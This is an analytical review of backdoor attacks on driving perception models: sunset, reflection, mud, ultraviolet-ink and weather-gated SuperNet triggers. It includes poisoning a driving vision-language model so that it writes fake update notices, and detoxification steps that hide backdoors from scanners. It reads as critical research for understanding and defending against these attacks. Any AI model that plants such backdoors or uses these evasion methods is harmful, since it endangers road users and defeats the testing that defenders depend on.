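The sunset examples were 250 pictures labelled "sunrise" in a public weather dataset. Cheng and colleagues converted a small part of the training images, 2% for CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories), and labelled them with the target class. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process and then releases the model for others to use.

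They attacked nine classifiers and tested each on 200 images. The table combines the results after poisoning with a control, the accuracy of the original, honest model on the same sunset images:

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR | Honest model's accuracy on sunset images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 91.4% | 91.6% | 97.8% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 92.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 61% |
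| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 98.5% | 58% |
| German traffic signs | NiN | 96.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 58% |
| German traffic signs | VGG | 97.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 88% |
| German traffic signs | ResNet32 | 96.7% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 79% |
| Faces | VGG | 83.1% | 80.7% | 85.2% | 81% |
| Faces | ResNet50 | 81.9% | 79.4% | 92.0% | 74% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | ResNet101 | 91.2% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 65% |

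Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.5 percentage points and in some cases rose slightly. On traffic signs, the NiN model without the backdoor misclassified 42% of the sunset images, compared with 4% of the clean ones. Cheng and colleagues explain that its training data had no images in the sunset style. A tester who saw errors rise at dusk could therefore attribute them to unfamiliar lighting, unless they noticed that nearly all the misclassified images were assigned to one class.

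The traffic sign images were 48 pixels square and the CIFAR-10 images 32, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on the larger and more varied frames from a car's camera. All the successes in the table also come from images that the generator converted.

### The purple shortcut

After simple poisoning, a purplish colour filter could activate the backdoor without any sunset. Every converted training image had both a purplish cast and the sunset style, so the two cues fit the labels equally well.

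Networks pick up colour cues easily. *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, 2023) exploits this with a trigger that shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount. People tend to recognise objects by their shape, so the shifted photographs still look natural.

Cheng and colleagues regarded the purple tint as a problem because it made the backdoor easy to find. They address it with a process they call controlled detoxification. First they compare how the network's neurons respond to clean and sunset versions of the same images, and pick out the neurons that respond much more strongly to the sunset versions. They then train a second generator to add only what activates these neurons, which in the first round amounts to little more than a colour filter. They add the resulting images to the training set with their correct labels and train the model again. The model can no longer fit all the labels by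 reacting to purple, because some purple images are now labelled with their original classes.

The model may then rely on another simple cue, so the attacker repeats the procedure until the second generator cannot find one or computing time runs out. In Cheng and colleagues' illustrated example, the first two rounds mainly produced colour filters and the third produced something subtler. For a VGG model trained on traffic signs, the number of strongly reacting neurons fell from round to round, especially in the early layers, which usually respond to simple features such as colours and edges. The attack success rate stayed high throughout, and a scanner that had flagged five of the nine models before detoxification flagged none afterwards.

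Detoxification, like training composite triggers with incomplete combinations, requires the attacker to have examples of everything that should not activate the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues controlled the training, so they could search for the missing examples automatically. An attacker who only supplies poisoned photographs would have to guess in advance which shortcuts the model might learn.

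Detoxification can remove only the cues that the second generator can reproduce, and that generator is slightly simpler than the one that makes the sunsets. The remaining cue could be the warm sunset light on the objects, or fine textures that the first generator leaves in every image it converts. Either would give the same results in the table above.

The DFST backdoor is meant to activate only on images that have passed through the attacker's secret sunset generator. The model is supposed to behave normally on all other images, so a photograph taken at dusk should not activate the backdoor. DFST therefore works more like a secret digital filter that resembles evening light than like a natural-condition trigger. An attacker who wanted cars to fail at sunset would need to train the model to respond to a broader trigger.

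### From synthetic weather to real weather

A model trained on artificial weather can go wrong for the attacker in two ways. It may activate when there is no such weather, because something else produces the cue it has learned, or it may remain inactive when the real weather arrives without that cue. Which of these happens depends on the cue:

| What the model may have learned | What else might activate it | When real weather might fail to |
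|---|---|---|
| A purplish tint | Coloured lighting, a badly set white balance | An orange sunset |
| Low contrast | Fog, a greasy lens | Heavy drops in clear air |
| One particular picture of rain | Almost nothing | Nearly always |
| Traces of one image generator | Other images from that generator | Nearly always |

These are possibilities that the experiments leave open, not measured results. But researchers have observed both kinds of failure with other triggers.

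The better documented problem is inactivity, in which the trigger is present but does not activate the backdoor. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that backdoors trained with a fixed trigger weaken when the trigger's appearance or position in the test image differs from that in training. They consider this the reason such attacks are far less effective in the physical world, where a camera records the trigger differently each time. Rain is an extreme case because its appearance and position change from frame to frame.

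*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) tested a poisoned lane-detection model on photographs of real traffic cones, taken on closed roads by day and by night. The attack worked on 57% of 100 photographs, a lower rate than in simulation, which the researchers attributed to not having retrained the model on physical scenes. When they added synthetic rain to the photographs, the rate fell to 45%. About one in five successful attacks therefore stopped working, though the paper describes the drop as slight. Cones are probably an easy case because they are much more uniform than weather.

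Objects other than the intended trigger can also activate a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face recognition models that learned a bandana as their trigger but also reacted to other accessories. The researchers added correctly labelled photographs of people in five different bandanas, retrained the models and tested them with 26 accessories. False activations became much rarer but did not disappear. For a rain trigger, an attacker could similarly add correctly labelled images of lawn sprinklers, spray from lorries and freshly washed streets. Without these images, a street-cleaning vehicle might activate the backdoor.

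Cheng and colleagues tested how well their trigger survived changes to the image, which was the closest they came to testing a different camera. For two traffic sign models, changing the brightness, colour saturation or contrast by 20% left the attack success rate between 97% and 99%. Stronger random noise reduced it to 71% for one of the models. The backdoors evidently did not depend on one exact shade. However, every test image came from the same generator, and changing the brightness would not remove the generator's traces.

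An attacker who wants a trigger to work outdoors can vary it during training, as *BadDreamer* does with the delivery rider it uses as a trigger. For a rain trigger, the attacker would have to vary the rain, from drizzle on the lens to standing water on the road, and keep everything else as similar as possible between rainy and dry images. This is harder than varying a rider because rain usually comes with wet roads, grey skies and headlights.

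Real rainy photographs with false labels would avoid a generator's artefacts but bring accidental cues of their own. If most of the rainy images come from one city or one camera, the model may learn to recognise the city or the camera instead of the rain. Images taken in light rain may also be a poor guide to a cloudburst. Yang, Zhang and Wang, in *ERF*, point out that many segmentation models perform well in light to heavy rain, but that datasets of violent rain, the World Meteorological Organization's most intense category, have been absent, so they built one.

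Attacks on driving models since 2025 have mostly treated weather as a disturbance rather than a trigger. The cones, the yellow rider and the moving vehicles in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* are all triggers that should work in any weather, and *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections. In remote sensing, where models interpret satellite and aerial images, Dräger, Ghamisi and Xu examined backdoors in scene classification and segmentation in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data* (2022), and noted that most existing attacks relied on visible triggers such as square patches. Haze or thin cloud would be the obvious natural condition to try as a trigger in remote sensing.

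Liu (2026) assembled 10,010 real traffic images in seven kinds of extreme weather, including rain, snow, fog and flooding, with boxes around 42,924 cars, people and other road users. To test a backdoor in real weather, an experimenter could train a detector with a synthetic rain trigger and compare it with a clean detector of the same design on these images. The test would need dry scenes with synthetic rain, real rainy scenes, and dry scenes with only a side effect of rain, such as lower contrast or darker asphalt. A backdoor that responded to synthetic rain but not real rain would be useless to an attacker who was waiting for the weather. If it responded to the side effect alone, its trigger would be something other than rain.

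## Reflections, dirt and lighting as triggers in road scenes

Researchers can put mud on a road or shine a lamp at a sign much more easily than they can produce heavy rain, so several studies of such triggers include physical tests, unlike the studies of attacks with synthetic weather. The triggers imitate or depend on natural optical effects, but in nearly every test researchers added them to the scene, either physically or with software.

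### A faint reflection over the scene

A camera behind glass records the scene in front of it and, more faintly, whatever the glass reflects. In 2020, Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Reflection Backdoor*, used this effect as the trigger for an attack they call Refool. They model a photograph with a reflection as

$$x' = x + x_R \otimes k,$$

where $x$ is the clean photograph, $x_R$ is a picture of the reflected objects, and filtering with $k$ (written $\otimes k$) dims, blurs or doubles that picture. If a pixel on a sign has a brightness of 120, the reflected object has a brightness of 200, and the glass reflects a fifth of the light, the result is 120 + 40 = 160. A reflection can only add light, whereas the rain overlay in the crowd-counting attack could also darken a pixel.

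The filter depends on the physical situation. The table gives the ASR for each type of reflection on German traffic signs:

| Situation | Effect of the filter | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and reflected object both in focus | Dims the reflection | 87.3% |
| Reflected object out of focus | Blurs the reflection | 90.5% |
| Thick glass that reflects twice | Makes two faint copies, slightly apart | 90.3% |
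| Random mixture of all three | Varies | 91.7% |

Refool is a clean-label attack, meaning that the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal it. Liu and colleagues added reflections only to images of the target class. They altered 20% of those images, or 0.9% to 3.2% of each traffic-sign dataset. A model trained on this data can learn to associate reflections with the target class. When a reflection later appears over a different sign, the model can then misclassify that sign as the target class.

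The mixed reflections had an ASR of 91.7% on Chinese signs and 85.7% on Belgian ones. The best of the other clean-label attacks tested reached 78% on German signs, 64% on Chinese signs and 52% on Belgian signs. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 3 percentage points. The images were at least 100 pixels on each side, larger than the 48-pixel signs in the sunset experiments.

However, Liu and colleagues added all the reflections with software. They chose them from 5,000 ordinary photographs by repeatedly training a model and counting how many test images each reflection pushed into the target class. They then drew on the 200 most effective for both poisoning and the final tests. The results therefore don't show whether an unfamiliar reflection, such as a dashboard in a windscreen, would activate the backdoor. If it did, an attacker wouldn't have to place anything in the scene, but the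 backdoor might activate so often that the developer would notice. If only the selected reflections worked, an attacker would have to get a suitable object to appear in the glass.

### Reflections that make a driving model ramble

A vision-language model (VLM) generates a text answer to a written question about images. A driving system could ask one what is ahead or what the car should do next. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* describes a backdoor that makes such a model write a long, irrelevant preamble before its answer.

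The researchers used DriveLM, a collection of driving scenes with questions, answers and images from six cameras. In 10% of the training scenes, they added a faint reflection of a person, a vehicle or a bird to the front camera's image and put either a funny story or a fake software update notice before the original answer. They then trained Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) and LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion) on the data.

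The ASR here is the share of triggered inputs for which the model wrote the preamble. It ranged from 0% to 46% for Qwen2-VL and from 13% to 43% for LLaMA-Adapter, depending on the reflected object and the preamble. Poisoning 20% of the data raised LLaMA-Adapter's ASR to 71% for bicycle reflections, while poisoning 5% gave an ASR below 3%. This backdoor was much less reliable than Refool and needed more poisoned data.

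The researchers measured delay by answer length in words, not in seconds. In their main example, reflections of motorbikes increased LLaMA-Adapter's average answer by about 30%, from 176.7 words to 228.8. Only 28% of the triggered inputs in that example produced the preamble. If the other answers kept their normal length, the affected answers grew by about 186 words on average, roughly doubling. A model that writes 100 words per second would need an extra 1.9 seconds for such an answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 26 metres.

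Software added these reflections too, but there is some evidence that the models learned to respond to reflections in general. A backdoor trained on bicycle reflections also responded to motorbikes and, more weakly, to less similar objects. Another, trained with the front camera, had an ASR of 43% for reflections in that camera and 37% for reflections in the rear one. An ordinary reflection might therefore activate such a backdoor without the attacker's help, though nobody tested this with real glass. A later attack, *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), uses graffiti as its visual trigger, which the attacker would have to paint unless suitable graffiti was already there.

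### Why a late answer is dangerous

A perception system's correct output can still lead to a crash if it arrives too late. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, notes that late detection also delays planning and control. Driving performance can drop abruptly as the delay grows. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested driving networks with artificial delays. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the networks completed at least 92% of routes, and collision rates were no higher than 25%. With 200 milliseconds, they completed at most 8%, and collision rates were between 83% and 100%.

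Large driving models are slow even without a backdoor. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 63 to 85 milliseconds per frame for traditional driving software, but 0.49 to 4.1 seconds for models that turn images and language into driving commands and for models that predict how a scene will develop. In one test, the car kept following its last command whenever a new plan took longer than 500 milliseconds, and one of the models, SimLingo, collided on 80% to 90% of routes. Freezing the camera image for up to three seconds did little harm if the model kept planning with the car's current speed and position. The danger came from following an outdated command. A long preamble would cause the same problem if the car had to wait for the end of the answer.

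Delay can also prevent a system from detecting a hazard in time. *LAVQA* (2025), which studies driving shared between a person and an automated system, includes a right turn that ends in a collision. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the system detected the high risk 0.29 seconds late, and with a delay of 300 milliseconds or more, it did not detect it before the collision.

*DrivingBench* (2026) measured delay on a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while a general-purpose AI model generated a command. With Astra, the quickest of the four models to issue commands, the car travelled a median of about 4 metres between the last image sent to the model and the moment the car accepted its command.

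The harm the reflection backdoor could do depends on what the VLM is used for. A long preamble is a nuisance if the model only explains the car's manoeuvres to passengers, but even a fraction of a second's delay matters if the planner needs the answer in order to brake. Cutting off long answers would limit the delay, but it could also remove the useful part, which comes last.

### Mud on the road or the lens

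Mud can get onto roads and lenses without an attacker, so it is closer to a natural-condition trigger than the other triggers in this section. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* introduces BadLANE, an attack in which scattered, mud-like brown pixels make a model misplace lane markings or miss them.

A traffic cone changes shape and size in the image as a car approaches it, which weakens a backdoor trained on one view of the cone. BadLANE instead uses a trigger with no fixed shape. In each poisoned image, it scatters 900 brown pixels, about 0.1% of the picture, within a small square at a random position. The model learned to respond to enough brown pixels in almost any arrangement.

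Mud is the trigger here, and weather is a disturbance because rain, snow, sunlight and shadow also change how the mud looks. The researchers therefore trained generators for different conditions. Each generator takes a clean image and produces a pattern that affects a clean lane model's internal features much as mud would in that condition. The researchers used these patterns in most of the poisoned images and mud-like spots under various conditions in the rest. Without the generators, the average ASR in changed weather and light fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

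BadLANE's ASR was on average 25.15 points higher than that of three older attacks, which used a white square, a blended image and a traffic cone. This average covers four very different results:

| Intended fault | What the model should report | Average gain in ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | No lane markings | 61.16 points |
| Offset | All markings shifted sideways | 24.47 points |
| Rotation | Markings turned by a few degrees | 14.53 points |
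| Straightening | Straight markings on a bend | 0.45 points |

The older attacks already scored between 86% and 95% on straightening, so there was little room for improvement. Many lanes in the data are probably almost straight, and for those lanes a correct prediction also counts as a successful attack.

In the offset results, ASR is the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of the attacker's false positions, not the share of images on which the attack works. With one model, the white square scored between 52.6% and 52.9% in all nine test conditions, which suggests a model can score about 53% even if the backdoor never activates. If so, the traffic cone attack on another model, LaneATT, had almost no effect in sunlight or shadow, where it scored 51% and 52%. BadLANE scored 92% and 94% on the same model.

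The researchers then let a backdoored LaneATT model steer a JetBot, a small robot, along a straight stretch of model road indoors at 1 km/h. They tested it on a clean road, with A4 stickers printed with mud patterns on the road, and with dirt on up to 10% of the lens. They ran each combination 20 times and counted the attack as successful if the robot left its lane:

| Camera and lighting | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers | Dirty lens |
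|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, about 100 lux | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down by 30°, about 100 lux | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, about 1,000 lux | 10% | 90% | 75% |

In the clean-road runs, the robot left its lane only once or twice in 20 attempts, so poor driving alone doesn't explain the failures with mud. But the researchers don't report testing a model without a backdoor on the same stickers or dirt. Dirt on a tenth of the lens might make such a model fail too, and so might an A4 sheet, which is large compared with a JetBot. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many of the failures the backdoor caused.

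In this test, the researchers put the stickers on the road and the dirt on the lens. On a real road, an attacker might not have to do either, because mud could come from a passing tractor or wet winter weather.

### A newer attack with mud and cones

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (CVPR 2026) presents DBALD, an attack that also uses mud or traffic cones. An image generator paints the object into a road photograph at the spot where small changes affect the lane model most. The result looks more natural than scattered brown pixels. In the more complex road scenes, one detector of artificial images flagged 59% of BadLANE's poisoned pictures and fewer than 3% of DBALD's.

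The researchers compared the two attacks on CULane, which contains complex city traffic, and on TuSimple, which contains motorway scenes. The table shows the average ASR over the faults they tested, with mud as DBALD's trigger:

| Lane model | BadLANE, CULane | DBALD, CULane | BadLANE, TuSimple | DBALD, TuSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 54.6% | 76.4% | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| ADNet | 54.6% | 66.5% | 63.3% | 80.7% |
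| SCNN | 66.4% | 70.7% | 90.4% | 93.5% |
| RESA | 68.9% | 73.4% | 91.8% | 95.4% |

DBALD's reported average improvement over earlier attacks is 10.87 points. Its lead over BadLANE alone ranges from 1.3 to 21.9 points. Both attacks were generally weaker in city traffic, so BadLANE's original results, which come mainly from TuSimple, probably overstate how well it would work there.

The supplement to *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* reports that the attack worked in 62% of 50 physical samples with real mud. With digitally inserted mud, the success rate across the four models was between 68% and 77% in normal light and between 62% and 72% at night. The size of the mud patch mattered more than the light. Reducing it from 40 pixels across to 10 lowered the success rate on one model from 74% to 32%, so a car would probably have to be fairly close to the mud before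 the backdoor activated.

The supplement also notes that mud-like textures did not appear in the clean training images, and that shapes like cones appeared in only 129. An attacker who used mud would therefore not face correctly labelled training examples that contradict the backdoor, as one who used rain would. A developer who tested the model only on similar images would never test it on muddy roads. After deployment, however, cars would meet real mud, including at times and places the attacker had not chosen.

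### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

Fluorescent ink lets an attacker choose when the trigger appears. The ink is transparent in ordinary light and glows under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker marks a traffic sign in advance and switches on the lamp when the target car approaches. Until then, passersby see nothing unusual, whereas they could notice and remove a sticker.

In *FRBAT* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images with irregular patches in the bright green of the glowing ink. They then tested the backdoor with a real sign on a closed road, at distances of 1 to 4 metres and angles of up to 25 degrees. By day, the attack worked in 90% to 100% of trials at 1 and 2 metres, but the pattern was not clearly visible at 3 or 4 metres. At night, the attack worked in at least 90% of trials at up to 3 metres and in 50% to 100% at 4 metres, depending on the angle.

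They also filmed one sign for a minute while switching the lamp on and off. The model read the sign correctly before they applied the ink and whenever the lamp was off and the ink was invisible. It misread the sign each time the lamp made the ink glow.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, assume an attacker who controls the whole training process. They used a red heart as the trigger and tested two object detectors and two VLMs on 104 photographs of real signs, with both the camera and the lamp 5 metres away. The attack made models miss a sign, detect a valid sign on a blank panel, or mistake one sign for another. For each of these three goals, it worked on at least 94% of the photographs with every model.

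Brighter surroundings weakened the attack. For the three models with published figures, ASR was 96–100% at up to 1,000 lux and 84–90% at 3,000 lux, the brightest level tested. Direct sunlight can be more than ten times brighter. Yuan and colleagues report an ASR of 91–96% in sunny weather. Because this is higher than at 3,000 lux, the sunny tests probably did not involve direct sun on the sign. ASR was highest under cloud, at 96–100%, compared with 89–93% in rain and 88–92% in fog.

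These triggers are conditional because the pattern appears only under particular illumination. They are not natural, because the attacker has to supply both the ink and the lamp. Darkness makes the glow easier to see, but darkness, rain or fog alone would not activate the backdoor. The lamp is not a gating condition in the sense used for weather, since the same model runs whether the lamp is on or off.

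Unlike a rain trigger, this one requires someone to mark each sign and light it at the right moment, but it lets the attacker choose the place, the time and, to some extent, the victim. Lasers offer similar control without ink, though the attacker still has to aim one at the sign. *LaserGuider* (2024) describes backdoors triggered by laser spots on traffic signs, with success rates above 90%.

### Activation in front of a real camera

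Unlike the synthetic-weather attacks, the mud and ink attacks worked when a camera photographed real mud or ink. Gu and colleagues had already shown that a physical trigger could work, using one photograph of a Post-it note, but the newer tests also varied the angle, distance and light. These changes often lowered the success rates, but the attacks still worked under a range of conditions.

One likely reason is that the researchers based the inserted triggers on measurements of real materials. *BadLANE* took its shades of brown from photographs of mud, and Wu and colleagues took their greens from photographs of glowing ink. Yuan and colleagues photographed the ink under different conditions and generated intermediate versions. *MOBA* applies the same principle to LiDAR by simulating how a chosen material reflects laser light, and reports high success rates outdoors. With this method too,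 the attacker has to put the material in the scene.

An attacker could also base a rain trigger on photographs of real rain, but rain's appearance is harder to capture. Unlike rain, mud and ink cover a limited area and have a characteristic colour, so a successful attack using a patch of mud is only weak evidence that a backdoor would respond to a real storm.

The lamp experiment suggests a way to test part of the effect. Researchers could photograph a closed road from a parked car, wet the surface with a hose, and photograph it again. The vehicles, signs and camera would stay the same, and the water would be real. Running a backdoored model and a clean one on both sets of photographs would show how much of any failure came from the backdoor and how much from the wet surface. This would be a direct test on a real wet road, which the published attacks lack, though it would not reproduce falling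 rain or a grey sky.

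## Weather that decides which model runs

A car may run different networks in different weather. If one of them has a backdoor, the attack can work only in weather where the car runs that network, even though no network has learned to recognise rain. Weather is then a gating condition, as in VillainNet, the attack by Oygenblik and colleagues.

The paper's example is a self-driving car that reads road signs. In a storm, the car switches to a larger, slower network because poor visibility makes accuracy more important and driving slowly gives it more time for each image. It uses a medium-sized network in drizzle and a small, fast one in sunshine. The attacker wants the backdoor to work only in the large network. A diagram in the paper shows the attacker's target attack success rates (ASRs), which are not measured results, as about 100% in the storm, 5% in drizzle and 0% in sunshine.

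With gating, the attacker avoids the hardest part of using weather as a trigger, which is teaching the backdoored network to recognize rain, because the car's software has already responded to the storm. The boundary is also probably sharper than a rain trigger's, since the software either selects a network or doesn't. However, the selection rule may depend on something other than the weather. If it depends on speed, the large network will also run in a traffic jam on a sunny day.

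### One network, many subnetworks

The networks in this example are subnetworks of a SuperNet, a single network with shared weights from which the car can select many smaller ones at run time. *Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the SuperNet design that VillainNet attacks. It has five stages. Each stage can use two, three or four layers, and each layer has three possible widths and three possible filter sizes. A layer therefore has 3 × 3 = 9 settings, a stage has 9² + 9³ + 9⁴ = 7,371, and the whole SuperNet has 7,371⁵, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, subnetworks.

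All the subnetworks fit into 7.7 million weights because they share weights. A subnetwork with two layers in a stage uses the first two of that stage's four layers. A narrow layer uses the most important channels of the full-width layer, and a small filter uses the centre of a large one.

Ordinary poisoning spreads between subnetworks because they share weights. Oygenblik and colleagues demonstrated this on a SuperNet for German traffic signs, based on MobileNetV3, a compact image network. They added a black square to 10% of the training images. When they trained the whole SuperNet on these data, practically every subnetwork they sampled had an ASR close to 100%. When they trained only one medium-sized subnetwork, every subnetwork that needed more than about 150 million arithmetic operations per image had an ASR above 50%. The subnetworks range from 123 million to 445 million operations,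 so a defender could have found the backdoor by testing almost any of them.

### Confining the backdoor

VillainNet confines the backdoor by training different subnetworks to give different answers to the same triggered images. Let $s^*$ be the subnetwork the attacker wants to corrupt and $s$ another one, drawn at random. As before, $T(x)$ is an image with the trigger, $y$ its correct label and $y_t$ the label the attacker wants. Training minimises

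$$d(s, s^*)\,\ell\big(M_s(T(x)),\,y\big) + w\,\ell\big(M_{s^*}(T(x)),\,y_t\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the training error, $d$ is the distance between the two subnetworks on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ sets the weight of the attack. The second term teaches the target subnetwork to give the attacker's label. The first teaches the other subnetwork to ignore the trigger, and it counts for more when the two subnetworks are further apart. Close relatives of the target receive little correction, so the backdoor can spread to them.

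The attacker benefits if the backdoor spreads to some subnetworks besides the target. A car choosing among 10¹⁹ subnetworks is very unlikely to select exactly the target, but it may well select one of similar size in every storm.

Oygenblik and colleagues tried three measures of the distance between two subnetworks: the difference in how much computation they need, the difference in their architecture (the width and depth of each stage), and how many parameters they share. The choice matters because subnetworks can be close by one measure and far apart by another. For example, two subnetworks that need 181.67 million and 181.91 million operations are less than 0.1% of the maximum distance apart by computation, but 40% by architecture.

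Despite its name, the shared-parameter distance as published measures closeness, since it equals 1 when the other subnetwork contains all of the target's weights. The formula would therefore apply the largest correction to the subnetworks that share the most weights with the target. If the researchers' code follows this definition, that could explain why the version using this distance confined the backdoor most tightly in their tests.

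### How well it worked

The main experiments used two SuperNets, one based on MobileNetV3 and one on ResNet, and trained each on German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10. In each of the four combinations, Oygenblik and colleagues attacked six subnetworks of different sizes, one at a time, using the computation distance. The trigger was a red square on the traffic signs and a green one on the CIFAR-10 images, again in 10% of the training images. After each attack they measured the ASR in the target and in the smallest, medium and largest subnetworks:

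| SuperNet and data | ASR in the target | ASR in the other subnetworks measured |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, CIFAR-10 | 93.6–99.9% | 9.8–14.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.2–99.9% | 1.6–15.6%, with exceptions of 72.3% and 99.4% |
| MobileNetV3, traffic signs | 75.0–99.3% | 1.7–4.7% |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 94.7–99.6% | 1.8–17.0% |

Random guessing would give an ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10, and a clean traffic-sign SuperNet assigned the attacker's label to about 3% of triggered images. Most of the other subnetworks therefore did not respond to the square. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 93% and 96% for traffic signs and between 80% and 89% for CIFAR-10.

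In one of the two exceptions, an attack on a fairly large subnetwork also gave the largest one an ASR of 72.3%. The paper suggests that similar architecture may have helped the backdoor spread. It doesn't discuss the other exception, in which an attack on a fairly small subnetwork gave the smallest one an ASR of 99.4%. A defender who tested only the smallest subnetwork would have caught that attack. The published results for the same attack also seem to have accuracy and ASR swapped for the medium and largest subnetworks, and the table above corrects for this.

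The paper's headline success rate is about 99%. Half of the 24 attacks reached that level, and the average was 96%. The weakest result, 75.0%, came from the smallest MobileNetV3 subnetwork on traffic signs. Results may vary considerably between training runs. An appendix to the preprint by Oygenblik and colleagues reports 91.3% for what appears to be the same attack on the smallest subnetwork, and 99.1% for the largest, which reached 80.7% in the main experiments.

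The appendix also shows that raising $w$ confines the backdoor more tightly but can make training unstable. In attacks on the medium subnetwork, raising $w$ from 1 to 5 reduced the average ASR across 100 random subnetworks from 19.6% to 4.5%. When attacks targeted the largest subnetwork, training repeatedly failed at the highest setting.

### Where the figure of 66 comes from

To estimate how hard the backdoor would be to find, Oygenblik and colleagues ran 12 attacks on the MobileNetV3 SuperNet for traffic signs and drew 1,000 random subnetworks after each. They counted a subnetwork as detectable if its ASR exceeded the average for a clean SuperNet by more than two standard deviations, calculated across the sample. If 44 of the 1,000 are detectable, a defender who picks subnetworks at random has to test about 23 (1,000/44) on average to find one.

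Each cell below gives the results for attacks on the smallest, medium and largest subnetworks, in that order:

| Distance used in training | Detectable subnetworks out of 1,000 | Average picks needed | Highest ASR in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 46, 43 | 100, 22, 23 | 65%, 82%, 45% |
| Computation | 44, 67, 66 | 23, 15, 15 | 20%, 46%, 9% |
| Architecture | 6, 32, 36 | 167, 31, 28 | 21%, 38%, 15% |
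| Shared parameters | 13, 28, 4 | 77, 36, 250 | 18%, 39%, 11% |

The 12 figures for picks average 66, and the highest is 250. After ordinary poisoning a single pick is enough, so the paper concludes that VillainNet multiplies the effort of testing by about 66.

A few high values raise this average. In half of the attacks, a defender would need fewer than 28 picks. The storm scenario also depends on the backdoor reaching subnetworks that need a similar amount of computation, and a defender needed only 15 to 23 picks against the attacks designed to do this. The figure of 250 comes from an attack that affects so few subnetworks that a car would rarely select one of them unless the attacker knew exactly which subnetworks the car used.

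The average does not guarantee detection, however. For a 95% chance of finding at least one detectable subnetwork, a defender needs about 200 random picks if one in 66 is detectable, and about 750 if only 4 in 1,000 are. The time this takes depends on the test. At ten minutes per subnetwork, 200 tests would take about 33 hours on one machine, which would be feasible for a car maker.

A more serious problem is that a real defender could not use this measure. Calculating an ASR requires images with the trigger, and a defender who has those already knows what to look for. Other defenders would have to run a scanner that searches for an unknown trigger, and many of the "detectable" subnetworks would give it very little to find. In the attack on the largest subnetwork with the computation distance, the published average and variance imply a cut-off of about 4%, and the highest ASR among the 66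 detectable subnetworks was only 8.5%. In six of the nine attacks that used a distance, no sampled subnetwork had an ASR above 21%. Finding these backdoors by random sampling could be much harder than the figure of 66 suggests.

### Testing only what the car will run

A car maker can test every subnetwork the car uses instead of sampling at random. In the storm example, the software selects one of three subnetworks, so testing them all takes three times as much work as testing one. A backdoor that is absent from all three cannot affect the car, even if many unused subnetworks contain it.

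VillainNet's attacker also needs to know the rule that selects the subnetwork, because an attack narrow enough to escape random sampling will hit the right subnetwork only if the attacker knows which one the car uses. Oygenblik and colleagues assume that the attacker can work out the rule by reverse engineering the software, but acknowledge that connecting a SuperNet's settings to real driving conditions is difficult. The car maker can find out which subnetwork the car uses more easily because it has the source code.

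A car might use more than three subnetworks. A rule based on processor load or battery charge as well as speed might select hundreds, and a software update could add more. But a car probably has no use for all 10¹⁹, because most differ too little in speed for anyone to measure the difference. Sahni, Varshini and colleagues (2021) point out in *CompOFA* that networks tend to work best when depth and width increase together, so they paired each depth with one width. This left three options per stage and 3⁵ = 243 subnetworks in all. The smaller family offered an equally good trade-off between accuracy and speed, covered the same range of hardware and took half as long to train.

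Oygenblik and colleagues used the CompOFA version of the MobileNetV3 SuperNet, and five of their six target configurations follow its pairing rule. A defender could test all 243 configurations that follow the rule in about 40 hours, at ten minutes each. Oygenblik and colleagues call an exhaustive search infeasible because a SuperNet can have up to 10¹⁹ subnetworks.

Gating by weather also helps the defender, because an engineer can force the storm subnetwork to run on a test bench and show it any image without waiting for a storm. The engineer still has to look for an unknown trigger in each subnetwork, which is the same problem as in any other network of that size.

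### What the publicity changed

The press release from Georgia Tech, where most of the researchers work, describes a more dramatic attack than the one in the paper:

| Press release | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Rainfall could trigger the attack | A coloured square was the trigger, and nobody varied the weather |
| The attack has a 99% success rate | ASR in the target subnetwork ranged from 75.0% to 99.9% |
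| Attackers gain control of the vehicle and could hold passengers hostage | Image classifiers gave wrong labels to still images |
| Any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI could be affected | The researchers attacked two SuperNets in a laboratory |
| Checking for the backdoor takes 66 times the computing power and is not feasible | Random sampling needed 15 to 250 picks on average |

The security news site iHLS repeated the rainfall scenario, reporting that the attack could activate when a vehicle's AI adjusts to rain and that the compromised system could then override normal controls.

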